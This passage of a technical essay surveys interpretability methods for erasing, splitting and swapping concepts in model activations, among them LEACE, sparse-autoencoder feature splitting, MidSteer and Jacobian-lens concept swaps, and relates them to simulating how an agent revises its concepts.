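| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
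| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure barely changed the loss, while removing part of speech at least doubled it in every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Both methods remove the same linear information, but the loss was higher with SAL, which shows that a cruder edit could easily exaggerate a concept's importance.

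The Pythia results are a reason for caution even with LEACE. Three of the four edited models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still assign higher probabilities to common tokens. These models assigned high probabilities to wrong tokens, which suggests that the edits also pushed them into off-distribution states. Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept, because every word has one. Belrose and colleagues say they would like to see tests on much narrower concepts that measure behaviour.

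A random erasure of the same rank may be a much smaller edit than the concept erasure, because two subspaces of equal rank can carry very different amounts of the activations' variance. A stricter control would also match the size of the edit, which in the two-dimensional example means a mean squared change of 3. If the concept erasure still has a larger effect than this control, the size of the edit cannot explain the difference.

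### What erasure imitates

After LEACE, the best linear predictor of a two-valued concept outputs the concept's base rate for every input. Suppose an experimenter erases the distinction between texts about phlogiston and other texts, and 30% of the texts used to fit LEACE were about phlogiston. A linear probe trained afterwards will assign the same 30% chance of being about phlogiston to an essay by Priestley and an article on sheep farming.

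Disbelief depends on the distinction that erasure removes. A modern chemist who doesn't believe in phlogiston can still tell the two texts apart, explain what Priestley would have predicted, and say that he was wrong.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows that an ideal eraser, which would remove all information about a concept and preserve everything else, sends an input's representation and its counterfactuals to the same point. A counterfactual here is the representation the input would have had if the concept had a different value. If the concept is religious belief, a believer's diary and its atheist counterpart get identical representations after erasure, so those representations can't show the change when a believer loses their faith.

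Erasure is a better match for de Blanc's agent, whose new physics may not include atoms at all. But that agent's goal becomes undefined, whereas the later layers of an edited language model still use the value along the concept's direction, which is now uninformative. Suppose an experimenter erases the distinction between diamonds and other stones in the diamond test. If the model's choices depended only on that distinction, it would treat diamonds, quartz and sapphires alike, and either keep or discard them all. An observer could mistake this for a decision to give up the goal.

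Moving every activation to the value it has when the concept is absent would be closer to disbelief, and an affine edit that switches a concept from one value to another can do that. But this requires a concept that can be absent, such as a headache in a medical complaint. There is no obvious way for a person to have no age.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *LIBERTy*, which compares methods for measuring how much a concept affects a model's predictions. They had GPT-4o write texts according to explicit causal rules, then write each one again with one concept changed but the same persona and narrative template. The difference between a model's predictions on the two versions was the reference effect. Their three datasets cover disease detection, the screening of job applicants, and violence against nurses. They used LEACE only on disease detection, where erasing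 a symptom means that the patient doesn't have it. They had no equivalent meaning for erasing concepts such as race or education.

LEACE did poorly even there. One measure was how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a predicted probability more. LEACE scored 0.46, about the same as random guessing. The best method, which looks for similar texts that have the other value of the concept, scored 0.75. These averages are not strictly comparable, because LEACE needs access to a model's activations and so could not be run on GPT-4o. LEACE did get two of the top three symptoms right in a ranking by overall importance for one model.

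One possible reason for the low score is that LEACE moves the average representation of posts with a headache and the average representation of posts without one to the same point, the average over all posts. This isn't the same as making the symptom absent, and Toker and colleagues were comparing the result with a text in which the symptom had changed.

Erasing a concept from activations is also different from removing knowledge from a model's weights. Activation erasure works only while the experimenter applies it. Weight editing aims to make a model lose facts about a topic, such as Harry Potter, in a lasting way, which is difficult. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed knowledge of 18 topics from two models, then trained the edited models on a few paragraphs about each topic. With earlier methods, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went back to answering 70–76%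 of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. When they also removed features of the topic from the token embeddings, their strongest method held the figure to 35%. A model that has lost facts in this way might still recognize the topic, and a model with a concept erased from its activations still has the facts in its weights.

### Recovery by nonlinear predictors

Zero covariance between the activations and the concept label rules out only linear predictors. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when a concept is absent, and $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability when it is present. The two classes have the same mean, so the activations are linearly guarded, but squaring the coordinate recovers the concept perfectly.

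To measure how much of a concept survives erasure in practice, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' embeddings of face photographs. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54–0.55, because means estimated from one sample don't exactly match those in another. Small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90, so a chance-level score on the fitting data is no evidence that the concept is gone.

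These were image embeddings, and text models may encode less information nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear erasure may be enough inside deep networks, because interpretability research has found that they mostly encode features in linear subspaces. But each MLP layer in a transformer is a nonlinear function of the residual stream, so the guarantee doesn't prevent a later layer from using a nonlinear trace of the concept to write it back in linear form.

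A linear signal can return soon after it is erased. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes applying LEACE at one point in the residual stream of a transformer trained on astronomical data, to erase a measure of how spread out an object is. The measure was no longer linearly accessible at that point. When the researchers fitted the eraser to randomly shuffled labels instead, a probe could still explain 90% of the variance in the measure, so the loss was specific to the real labels. Immediately after the next block's attention layer, however, a probe on the erased stream explained 90.9% of the variance, compared with 91.2% without the edit. The erasure still had an effect further on, where a probe for the object's redshift explained 86.5% of the variance, compared with 91.8% without the edit and 90.8% with the shuffled labels.

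An experimenter who erases a concept at a single layer of a language model should therefore check whether the concept reappears after each later layer. Concept scrubbing partly avoids this problem by removing the linear signal each time it returns.

### Damage to related concepts

Almost every text about phlogiston is also about burning. When two concepts are this closely correlated, making one linearly guarded necessarily removes some information about the other.

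Let $z$ be the concept to erase and $y$ a concept to keep, both either 0 or 1. Their association is

$$\beta = \Pr(y=1 \mid z=1) - \Pr(y=1 \mid z=0)$$

Take a linear score $s$ that carries information about $y$ and no further information about $z$. Its average then differs between the two groups of $z$ by

$$\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid y=0]\big)$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, the bracket must be zero, and the score is not informative about $y$. He and colleagues conclude that after global erasure, any linear score still informative about $y$ must also carry information about $z$ among inputs with the same value of $y$.

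They show on 19,237 chest X-rays that erasing one concept can also remove linear information about a correlated one. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube and aimed to keep the presence of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasure reduced the AUC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUC of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information remained in a form that linear probes could not use.

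The same argument helps explain why gender gaps returned in the biographies when Belrose and colleagues fitted a new classifier. They measured those gaps within each profession, but LEACE makes men and women match only on average across all professions.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege et al., 2025) introduced SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that protects a chosen concept. Like LEACE, SPLINCE sets the activations' covariance with the erased concept to zero, but it also keeps their covariance with the protected concept unchanged. It makes the smallest edit that satisfies both conditions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the protected concept's covariance with the activations points along $(1, 1)$. The edit must send $(1, 0)$ to zero and leave $(1, 1)$ where it is. The only linear map that does so replaces the first coordinate with the second,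 so $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1 - x_2$, which is 4 instead of LEACE's 3. If the two covariances point in the same direction, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE tends to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the two concepts are highly correlated. In language models, it let them influence stereotypes while preserving factual information about gender. He and colleagues found almost no advantage over LEACE on the X-rays, because they trained new linear probes after the edit. Both methods remove the same single direction, and a newly trained probe can compensate for any difference in how they rearrange the rest. But the later layers of a language model process the edited activations with fixed weights, so it matters that the protected concept stays where it was.

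A more thorough remedy is conditional erasure, which He and colleagues call TC-LEACE. It removes the covariance with $z$ separately among inputs with $y = 1$ and inputs with $y = 0$, and deliberately leaves whatever one could infer about $z$ from $y$ alone. On the X-rays, the linear probe for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865. Predictors that were given the diagnosis identified tubes about equally well after conditional erasure (AUC 0.767) and after LEACE (AUC 0.771), so the additional damage from LEACE gave no extra protection against them.

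For phlogiston, conditional erasure would remove the difference between phlogiston texts and other texts about burning, and leave the concept of burning intact. This seems much closer to what a revision of chemistry should do. But it requires examples of every combination of the two concepts, some of which may be rare. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and texts about phlogiston that never mention burning may be just as rare. The benefit depends on a strong association between the concepts. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly related, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

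### Nonlinear erasure in late 2026

Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Later methods therefore aim for strong results on realistic data, or for guarantees under idealized conditions.

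Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of networks. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $e(x)$, and a decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from the code together with the concept's value $c$. The training objective penalizes both reconstruction error and statistical dependence between the code and the concept:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{dependence}(e(x), c)$$

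Since the decoder gets the concept's value separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is completely independent of the concept, the code holds everything in the activation except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the activation encodes, but phlogiston isn't independent of burning. Training also isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction and complete independence.

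The results are still considerably better than those of earlier nonlinear methods. On BERT embeddings of biographies, the method reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 61% with Obliviator, the previous best method, even with access to the profession labels. On LLaMA-3.2-1B embeddings, profession accuracy was about 81%, compared with 66–74% for Obliviator, but gender prediction accuracy remained at around 63%.

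It is harder to say how much these methods spare related concepts. *MANCE* (2026), which describes a nonlinear eraser that can run on top of LEACE, tests this by erasing each of 40 facial attributes in turn and checking the five other attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. It also tests text models on pairs such as gender and profession. An experimenter simulating a revision could choose control concepts in the same way.

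Using the code from Simai and colleagues inside a language model presents another obstacle. The later layers take a residual-stream vector as input, and the decoder can produce one only if it is given a value for the concept. Simai and colleagues use this to steer a model away from toxic text by decoding with the value "non-toxic". Someone who wanted the model to continue without the concept would still have to supply a value, and for age or gender, no available value means that the concept is absent.

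## Splitting one concept into two

LEACE erases a concept by applying one formula to every activation. Splitting a concept takes more steps because the experimenter has to find two narrower concepts that share a direction, decide which one applies to each input, and write that one into the activation.

### A parent and its sub-concepts

Suppose a model represents jadeite as $(1, 1, 0)$ and nephrite as $(1, -1, 0)$. Their mean, $(1, 0, 0)$, is the direction of the parent concept, jade. Two units of jadeite give the activation $(2, 2, 0)$, and two units of nephrite give $(2, -2, 0)$. Removing the component along the jade direction leaves $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, -2, 0)$. A linear probe can still separate these, so erasing a general concept can leave the distinction between its subtypes intact.

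Real models seem to have a similar geometry. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that language models represent a categorical concept with a direction that indicates whether the concept is present and a low-dimensional subspace that contains its possible values.

The parent direction an experimenter finds depends on the examples they use. If 90% of the jade in the examples is jadeite, the mean is $(1, 0.8, 0)$. Scaled to unit length, this direction gives a reading of 1.41 for jadeite and 0.16 for nephrite. Experimenters should therefore balance the examples before splitting the parent, or they may split something close to jadeite instead.

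### Finer features from larger dictionaries

The experimenter usually doesn't know the sub-concepts' directions in advance. Sparse autoencoders, the networks behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, can find candidates without labeled examples. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list $f$ of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

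Here $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the entries of $f$ from being negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activity in $f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this size from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. Many researchers call the dictionary's entries "latents" to avoid assuming that they match the model's own features.

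Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 latents, three did: one mostly for letters in base64, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. With 16,384, many more did, a pattern called feature splitting.

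The finer latents also differ in the predictions they support. The latent for digits in base64 supports another digit as the next token much less, probably because two digits in a row usually form a single token. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer latent for "the" in machine-learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier". The latents do not form a neat tree, because those at one dictionary size can both split and merge at the next.

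Some latents in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one lacks, rather than splitting an existing latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes. A latent from the larger dictionary supplies new information if adding it improves the smaller one's reconstructions, and duplicates information already there if it makes them worse. Its cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions scaled to unit length) to the smaller dictionary's latents predicts fairly well which will happen. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

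A finer latent can also be a combination of concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may have six latents, while a larger one may have nine, including one for "blue square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 entries and used about four for each latent. The entries for the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people, German and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions are far from complete. But they are a good reason to check whether a supposed sub-concept is a narrower form of the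 parent concept or a combination of the parent and something unrelated.

### How the parent gets lost

The general concept survives most scientific splits. Carbon-13 is still carbon, and chemists who know about it still use the general word. Sparse autoencoders tend to lose the general concept, and the jade example shows why. One dictionary might have a latent for jade and two more for the directions $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$. To rebuild $(2, 2, 0)$, it needs two active latents with a total activity of $2 + 2 = 4$. Another dictionary might have a unit-length latent for each mineral and none for jade, so it needs only one active latent, with an activity of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary without a jade latent.

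Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result for an idealized version of this training objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is, so no latent can relate to another the way a child concept should relate to its parent. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is not evidence that models lack hierarchies, since the training objective would break up a hierarchy even if the model had one.

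In a related failure called feature absorption, the parent latent remains but is inactive on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how autoencoders represent the first letters of words, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B, in *A is for Absorption*. They found some ordinary splitting, such as one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for a lowercase "l". But they also found that a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S" was inactive on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". This latent was about five times as active as the general one would normally be, so it added about as much of that component to the residual stream as the general one would have.

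Chanin and colleagues then set the "short" latent to zero, which affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, so the model was using the absorbed component. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it became more common with larger dictionaries and greater sparsity. In artificial data with four features, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only alongside another.

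An experimenter who switches off a "jade" latent might therefore leave much of the jade concept intact in the latents for particular minerals or objects. A probe trained on balanced examples of jade identifies the parent direction more reliably.

Several newer autoencoders try to keep parent and child latents together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, allow a child latent to be active only when its assigned parent is. They show that this condition isn't enough to identify real sub-concepts. One latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", had an apparent child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The child met the condition only because the time latent was faintly active on political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child concept. In GPT-2 Small, their method found many more pairs that met both conditions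 than earlier autoencoders did, although some of its pairs still fail the second. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time.

Absorption can also be gradual. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found that a parent feature's activity may decline as its child's grows, without ever reaching zero. They conclude that good hierarchies remain difficult to establish.

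### Does dictionary size decide where the split falls?

If larger dictionaries keep producing finer latents, the boundary between two sub-concepts may come from the researcher's choice of dictionary size. Dorrell's mathematics supports this worry, because a dictionary that grows without limit divides the data until every activation direction has its own latent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle, which has no natural divisions. The autoencoders cut the circle into arcs, and larger dictionaries produced more and shorter arcs. The days of the week lie on a circle in some language models, so similar cuts could occur there.

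Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with one latent. On this view, a larger dictionary reveals distinctions the model was already making. The evidence from "Einstein" and "blue square" counts against treating the finest latents as basic, but it doesn't refute the conjecture for all such latents. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

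There is also evidence that splitting can stop. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes tests on small networks whose task put a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the hidden layer, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was adequate but kept growing if it was weak. Michaud and colleagues likewise found that their autoencoders stopped splitting curved shapes early if the data also varied in magnitude. They could not determine whether this happens in real language models.

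Dictionary size affects which splits a researcher sees, but not whether the model treats the two halves of a split differently. An experimenter can test for a difference by changing one half at a time and comparing the effects on the output. If a split appears at only one dictionary size and its halves have the same effects, there is little reason to attribute the split to the model.

### A conditional edit

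Once the experimenter has two sub-concepts, the edit has to depend on the input. Ordinary steering adds the same vector $v$ every time, at a fixed strength $\alpha$. Conditional steering scales the vector by a gate $g(h)$ between 0 and 1, in the formulation that *GAPS* (2026) gives:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,g(h)\,v$$

The steering method CAST uses a condition vector to detect the contexts in which to steer and a separate behaviour vector to steer, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains. The method in *IDEEA* (2026) comes closer to splitting a concept. It can assign each activation to the nearest of several clusters and steer with a direction specific to that cluster. These methods are designed to produce a target behaviour or concept, such as non-toxic text, not to divide a concept in two.

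The following edit is an illustration of how one might do that, not a published result. Let $p(h)$ be the reading along the parent direction, and let $g$ be the probability that the input concerns the first kind of thing. Two new directions, $n_1$ and $n_2$, stand for the two kinds:

$$h' = h + p(h)\,\big[\,g\,n_1 + (1-g)\,n_2\,\big]$$

Suppose the concept is an invented mineral, and the model represents every sample of it as $(2, 0, 0)$. Let $n_1 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $n_2 = (0, 0, -1)$.

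| Input | $g$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the first kind | 1 | $(2, 0, 0)$ | $(2, 0, 2)$ |
| Sample of the second kind | 0 | $(2, 0, 0)$ | $(2, 0, -2)$ |
| Sample of unknown kind | 0.5 | $(2, 0, 0)$ | $(2, 0, 0)$ |
| Something else | any | $(0, 3, 0)$ | $(0, 3, 0)$ |

This version keeps the parent component, as it should for the isotopes of carbon, which are all still carbon. To imitate a theory that drops the general concept, the experimenter would also subtract the parent component, leaving $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 0, -2)$.

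The arithmetic is easy, but training did not teach the model's later layers to use a direction that someone has just made up. The experimenter could borrow the directions of an existing distinction, such as jadeite and nephrite, but the model might then apply what it knows about jade to the new mineral, and the experiment would no longer simulate splitting the original concept.

The experimenter also has to supply the gate with each sample's classification, for example from a laboratory result elsewhere in the prompt. Both kinds of sample have the same activation before the edit, so no probe at that point in the model can distinguish them.

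### Distinctions the model already has

An autoencoder can only find a split in activations that already differ, but a scientific split may introduce a distinction that nobody was making, such as the one between rest mass and relativistic mass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them through reconstruction without further assumptions.

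The model might not use a split that an autoencoder finds. Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might recover features that the model could not access.

Splits found this way could still help simulate a later stage of concept revision. After an agent learns that there are two kinds of jade, it has to decide which of them its old goal covers. A language model that already distinguishes jadeite from nephrite faces the same decision if its instructions mention only jade. Simulating the earlier stage, when the distinction first appears, would require something like the invented mineral.

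There is very little direct evidence on how language models behave after a concept is split. The ablation of "short" shows that a narrow latent can carry information about its parent, but Chanin and colleagues did not divide a concept and then test the model's choices. The different predictions of the base64 latents come from an unedited model. To test behaviour, an experimenter could tell a model to preserve samples of the invented mineral, explain that only one kind survives contact with water, and apply the conditional edit before asking how to clean each sample. The model should treat the two kinds differently only when water is involved. As a matched control, the experimenter could replace $n_1$ and $n_2$ with random directions of the same length. If the model does just as well with those, the content of the installed directions did not produce its choices.

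## Replacing one concept with another

Replacing a concept is easier than splitting one in one respect, because the model usually has directions for both the old concept and the new one. Splitting a concept may require the experimenter to invent directions that the model's later layers never learned to use. To replace a concept, the experimenter removes the old direction, adds the new one at a suitable strength, and changes nothing else.

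### From adding a vector to matching covariances

The simplest method is to average the model's activations over texts about each concept, then add the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. Suppose activations have two dimensions and average $(4, 0)$ for texts about horses and $(0, 4)$ for texts about motorcycles. Adding $(-4, 4)$ moves the horse average to the motorcycle average. But it also moves the motorcycle average to $(-4, 8)$, which is probably off-distribution, and moves an activation for a text about cows from $(3, 1)$ to $(-1, 5)$.

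A reflection adapts the change to the activation. If $s$ is a unit vector along the difference between the two means, the edit is

$$h' = h - 2(h \cdot s)\,s$$

In the example, this exchanges the two coordinates. Horses and motorcycles trade places, and the cow moves only to $(1, 3)$.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, connect this reflection to LEACE. Instead of setting the activations' covariance with the concept label to zero, their LEACE-Switch reverses it, again with the smallest possible affine edit:

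$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(x), z) = -\operatorname{Cov}(x, z)$$

The solution doubles LEACE's correction. In the two-dimensional example where LEACE moved $(3, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, LEACE-Switch moves it to $(-2, 1)$. The plain reflection is the special case where activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction.

LEACE-Switch always works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every text falls under either the concept or its opposite, and most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore propose a second edit, MidSteer, with separate labels $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the old and new concepts. Its condition is

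$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(x), z_1) = \operatorname{Cov}(x, z_2)$$

After the edit, the activations are related to the horse label as they used to be related to the motorcycle label. For one pair of concepts with covariances $c_1$ and $c_2$, and with $\Sigma$ invertible, the smallest edit that satisfies this is

$$f(x) = x + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_1}$$

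The same fraction appears in LEACE's formula for a two-valued concept. LEACE subtracts that multiple of $c_1$, and MidSteer also adds the same multiple of $c_2$. For the activation $(3, 1)$ the fraction is 2.5, so if $c_2 = (0.5, 1)$, MidSteer moves it to $(0.5, 1) + 2.5\,(0.5, 1) = (1.75, 3.5)$. An activation of $(0.5, 1)$, which lies along the new concept's covariance, does not change because its fraction is zero.

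Gaintseva and colleagues compared the three edits on the image generator SDXL and scored how well each image matched a given concept. When the prompt asked for a horse, all three produced motorcycles. When it asked for a motorcycle, the reflection lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to 52.9 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 53.3, and both raised the horse score from 51.8 to about 68. MidSteer left the motorcycle score at 70.7. This difference matters for simulating a revision because an agent that comes to describe atoms in terms of quantum fields shouldn't also start treating quantum fields as atoms.

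MidSteer was also tested on replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At its highest strength, it reduced a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and hardly affected unrelated concepts, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. As far as these measures show, the edit removed part of one concept without adding any of the other.

### Directions from the Jacobian lens

All these edits require texts labeled with each concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues avoid this requirement with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they tested. The team released its code and prompts, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models because the weights are not public.

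The J-lens measures how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's later output. Suppose increasing one coordinate by 0.01 raises the score of the token "spider" by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The average effect is then 3 per unit. Collecting these averages for every coordinate gives the J-lens vector for "spider".

In practice, the researchers compute the effects on the final residual stream first. For each layer $\ell$, they average a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, over a thousand texts:

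$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the token position where the push occurs, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one vector per token. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to mention spiders from how one particular text uses them.

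An older method, the logit lens, applies the final scoring matrix directly to earlier layers, as though every layer used the same coordinates. Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's output, and often shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing directions from either older method.

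Although a J-lens vector is defined by its effect on a word, one of the paper's examples suggests that it can represent what the word means, such as the substance diamond, and not just the word. The model answers a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small". When the researchers exchanged the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The answer would not have changed this way if the vectors affected only the English words.

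### Exchanging two coordinates

To replace a source concept $s$ with a target concept $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate how much of each the activation contains:

$$V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. This is a concept swap. Let $v_s = (1, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the activation be

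$$h = 3v_s + 0.5v_t = (3.3,\, 0.4)$$

The pseudoinverse recovers $c = (3, 0.5)$. Exchanging the entries gives

$$h' = 0.5v_s + 3v_t = (2.3,\, 2.4)$$

Inner products would have given the wrong amounts. The two vectors are not perpendicular, so the inner product of $h$ with $v_t$ is 2.3 even though the activation contains only 0.5 of $v_t$. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap. If the activation had a third coordinate, perpendicular to both vectors, the swap would not change it.

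An experimenter can also double the change, which in this example gives $(1.3, 4.4)$. The amount of $v_s$ is then $-2$, so the edit suppresses the old concept as well as exchanging it for the new one.

Like a reflection, a swap works in both directions. If a text mentions spiders in one place and ants in another, the same edit turns each into the other. Unlike LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, a swap does not use the activations' covariance, so it leaves in place anything else in the activation that is correlated with spiders.

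### Spiders, ants and a smuggled answer

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this with 50 prompts that have two such steps, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as a success if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would rarely produce the specific answer each trial required, so the successes are good evidence that the replacement concept caused the new answers.

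The result could still have a less interesting explanation. The vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6". The swap would then add some of the vector for "6" directly, and the model would not have to work out the answer from "ant".

To test whether the spider swap worked only by inserting the answer "6", the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly, at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If so, both edits should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers calculate the new answer from the new concept. The vectors may still contain some trace of the answer, but such a trace can't explain the timing.

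Another of their experiments shows that a swap can work by changing only a small part of the activation. They built a separate direction for each intermediate concept, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then approximated this direction with up to 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained only 10–15% of its variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping this approximation changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about the same as swapping the original J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest of the direction worked 28% of the time, and 6% when they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values.

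The model's weights may explain this. In its middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A random direction of the same length is therefore a fairly weak matched control, because later layers would respond less to it regardless of its meaning.

After a successful swap, the activation still contains most of what distinguishes a prompt about China from other prompts, along with a small component for France that determines the answer. An agent that had really changed its mind would presumably not have this mixture.

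### One swap and several questions

A revised concept should affect the answer to every question that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the same swap to several questions about the same thing. When they replaced the concept of France with that of China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, although every prompt still said "France".

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, and each item could be replaced by any of the other three, so there were $4 \times 4 \times 12 = 192$ trials. The correct answer for the new item ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the replacement was made at double strength.

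These totals combine categories with very different results. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Month swaps fell in between, and animal swaps rarely worked. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original item, often with the new item's answer further down its list of predictions. The edit seems to have shifted the predictions toward the new item's answer, but not enough to make it the top one.

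The country results also show that a single substitution can give consistent answers. There were 12 pairs of countries and only six failures, so the answers to all four questions must have been correct for at least six pairs.

The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the old concept's J-lens vector was present before the edit. Vectors for countries were strongly present, while those for number words were weak. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers somewhere that J-lens vectors don't capture, or it may represent those numbers along directions other than the vectors for their names. Either way, an experimenter should check that a direction is active before concluding anything from a failed swap.

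### Which uses of a concept change

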